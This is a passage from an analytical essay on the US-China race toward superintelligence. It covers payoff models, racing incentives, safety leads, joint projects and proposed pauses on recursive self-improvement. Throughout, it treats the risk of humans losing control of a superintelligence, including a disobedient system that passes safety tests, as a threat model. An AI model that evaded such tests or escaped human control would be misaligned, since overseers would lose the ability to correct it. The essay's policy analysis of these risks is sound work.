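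A decisive advantage also requires very fast progress, because other countries could keep up with gradual improvement. But that speed leaves the builder little time to check that each generation of AI obeys. The conditions that make winning valuable therefore also tend to make o low. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state might gain a decisive advantage through slower, steadier progress, but they think its rivals would anticipate this and either intervene or copy it.

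None of this depends on the builder being American. A Chinese project in the same position would have just as little time for testing and the same fear of attack.

Many people describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back, provided the other does too. Their illustrative payoffs to one state are as follows. (The table in their paper swaps the 0 and the 2, but their explanation makes clear which way round they belong.)

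| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. The state should therefore hold back if p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think a treaty could work even if verification is far from perfect. But the threshold depends on the payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above 50 per cent. If winning alone were worth more than mutual restraint, the state would race even if it were sure its rival would hold back.

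A lot depends on how governments rate the dangers. Katzke and Futerman imagine American officials who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. If the officials think Chinese domination would be as bad as losing control, they should build it. The physicist Arthur Compton would have disagreed. He said that accepting slavery under the Nazis was better than risking the end of mankind.

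The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite preference to Compton's. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Builders differ in their tolerance for risk, and this could matter a great deal. But the difference need not follow nationality, since Compton and the people who used the slogan could all have been Americans.

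With many builders, the least cautious may also decide the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the "unilateralist's curse". If each of ten builders has an independent 10 per cent chance of going ahead recklessly, the chance that at least one does is about 65 per cent. A 2020 study cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and the people behind several of them dismissed concerns about safety. Few of those programmes could afford to build superintelligence today, so the danger is smaller than it would be if all 72 could.

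### Whether the United States and China are racing

Rendall and colleagues warn of three risks of a race: that the United States could lose, that the race could start a war, and that humans could lose control of AI. War is a risk partly because AI is harder to count than missiles. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead, or one could enter a crisis without knowing that the other had broken into its computers.

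A government might not start a war to stop a rival's superintelligence project. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would also add to the existing dispute over the island.

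Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence because they don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Chinese officials also don't obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if they were trying to get there first. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further and concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing, and much of the lobbying comes from technology companies.

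The American government hasn't consistently behaved as if it were racing either. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

This evidence is mostly about public behaviour, and a government with a secret project would try to behave much the same way in public. Still, if only one side is racing, it has less to fear from slowing down than it thinks.

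### Spending a lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner instead saw the danger as a reason for the United States to get well ahead, so that it could be careful. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that a healthy lead would let the country "cash in" part of it, for example by doing extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

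The race model gives this some support. When capabilities are public and e is 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2, while one that is 1 or more ahead chooses complete safety. An American victory might therefore be safer than a Chinese one if the American builder is likely to have the larger lead, but a Chinese builder with the same lead would have the same incentive.

A lead over rivals helps a builder keep control only if the builder is willing to use the extra time for safety. Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would treat a safety regime as an important goal. He also seemed to assume that it could reach superintelligence without China attacking first, and then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm. If gaining the lead provokes a rival to speed up, the builder may have less time than it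 started with.

American companies' leads may also be small. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news coverage, reports Dario Amodei as saying that only a few months usually separate the leading American laboratories, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A company a year ahead of China but two months ahead of an American competitor could give up only two months of its lead before the competitor overtook it. It could use the rest of its lead over China only if the American companies slowed down together.

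Companies sometimes give up part of a lead. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably lost "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead. This is the company's own account, and delaying a product is different from slowing the research inside the company, where recursive self-improvement would take place.

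### Joint and constitutionally bound projects

If several states built superintelligence together, none of them would need to give up its lead, because they would have no rivals to stay ahead of. Some writers propose concentrating advanced AI research in an international monopoly like the one the American government proposed for atomic energy in 1946. That plan failed, and Rendall and colleagues expect AI proposals to meet some of the same obstacles. The partners might also suspect one another of planning to take over the project, so some of the enmity between them would remain.

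A joint project could raise o by slowing down and raise g by giving more people the standing to refuse. Citizens of a partner state might have some influence over a system that would otherwise be entirely foreign. But a larger committee doesn't necessarily understand a superintelligence any better, and adding members helps little if none of them can follow the system's reasoning.

A national project could instead bind itself by law. Katzke and Futerman suggest that superintelligence would need constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as a soldier must refuse an illegal order. But they doubt that such limits would hold, given how much power superintelligence would create, and say the best result might be "enlightened despotism". For this they cite an essay by Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh on republican constitutionalism, the tradition of restraining power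 by dividing it.

This doubt concerns popular control more than human political control, since an enlightened despot could be human. But constitutional limits might also protect human control by preventing one frightened leader from ordering the project to skip its tests. These limits would be least likely to survive a race, since Katzke and Futerman expect a racing project to work quickly, in secret and without public input.

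### Slowing every builder down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed slowing the whole field so that no careful builder has to fall behind. First, AI companies would give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

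In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and wrote that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and by the societies that govern it. This contradicts the claim that it makes no difference who builds superintelligence.

Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei offered more assertion than evidence for this claim. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz saw no explanation of how the company would find out. He also thinks Amodei has to take this position because Anthropic's strategy makes no sense without it. Amodei could still be right, but his need to take the position is a reason to look for other evidence.

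The November essay proposed a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027.

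Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day wait wholly inadequate. He supposed the explosion might take six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, far less than the year or two Amodei had hoped for in September. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, which is much closer. A builder also gains nothing from a wait unless it uses the time to look for faults.

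Amodei has considered tying the pace of development to evidence instead of a fixed wait. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes checkpoints at which a model that reached a certain level of capability couldn't be advanced further until its developer showed that it had specific safety properties. This would deal with the main weakness of a fixed wait, but somebody would have to design tests that a disobedient system couldn't pass.

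Outsiders also can't easily check a voluntary slowdown. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the delayed training run. Embedded evaluators could help, although Mowshowitz reports that AI companies have not given them the full access they promised. A law would bind careless companies as well as careful ones, but Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had said nothing about how to control the officials who would enforce it. If one regulator could stop every project except the government's own, the law might help keep AI obedient while making it easier for a small group to take power.

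A law in one country wouldn't slow builders in another. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he wants to combine a slowdown with restrictions on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The restrictions might preserve the lead that gives American builders room to slow down, but they could also increase the hostility that makes slowing down dangerous. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's *Global Times* called his proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

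Other proposals start with international agreement. Rendall and colleagues list several calls for restrictions or a moratorium, including William MacAskill's proposal for a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, both from 2026. IFP, an American think tank, wants the United States to use its existing AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance.

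Katzke and Futerman think verification would be easier for superintelligence than for military AI in general. Building superintelligence would require enormous data centres, which satellites can see and inspectors could check without examining every army's software. They admit that this would change if companies could spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let people eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement might therefore give researchers years for safety work without preventing superintelligence permanently.

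### The builder's flag and the builder's pace

Rival states could also make one another's projects safer. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence, so a government that solved alignment would have a reason to publish the solution. Every builder would then be likelier to keep control, and who built superintelligence would matter less. But a better alignment method might also help a rival build a more useful system, so governments may not share as freely as this argument implies.

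There is little reason to think that an American builder would be much likelier to keep control than a Chinese one that took equal care and had equal time. But a builder with a year to spare could do tests that it would skip if it had a week. The pace and manner of building therefore probably affect o more than the builder's nationality does. They may also affect g, because officials with more time can learn to question their systems. Nationality still matters a great deal for which humans would rule, and it can affect the pace if one government is readier to accept limits.

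So the claim that every builder has the same odds is probably false, unless k is close to zero or people would lose control even if the systems obeyed them. The narrower claim that replacing the leader in a close race may change little is more plausible, because whoever is in front has a strong reason to hurry. If so, a government that wants humans to stay in control should care more about ending the race than winning it, unless it has good reason to think its rival would be reckless even without a race.
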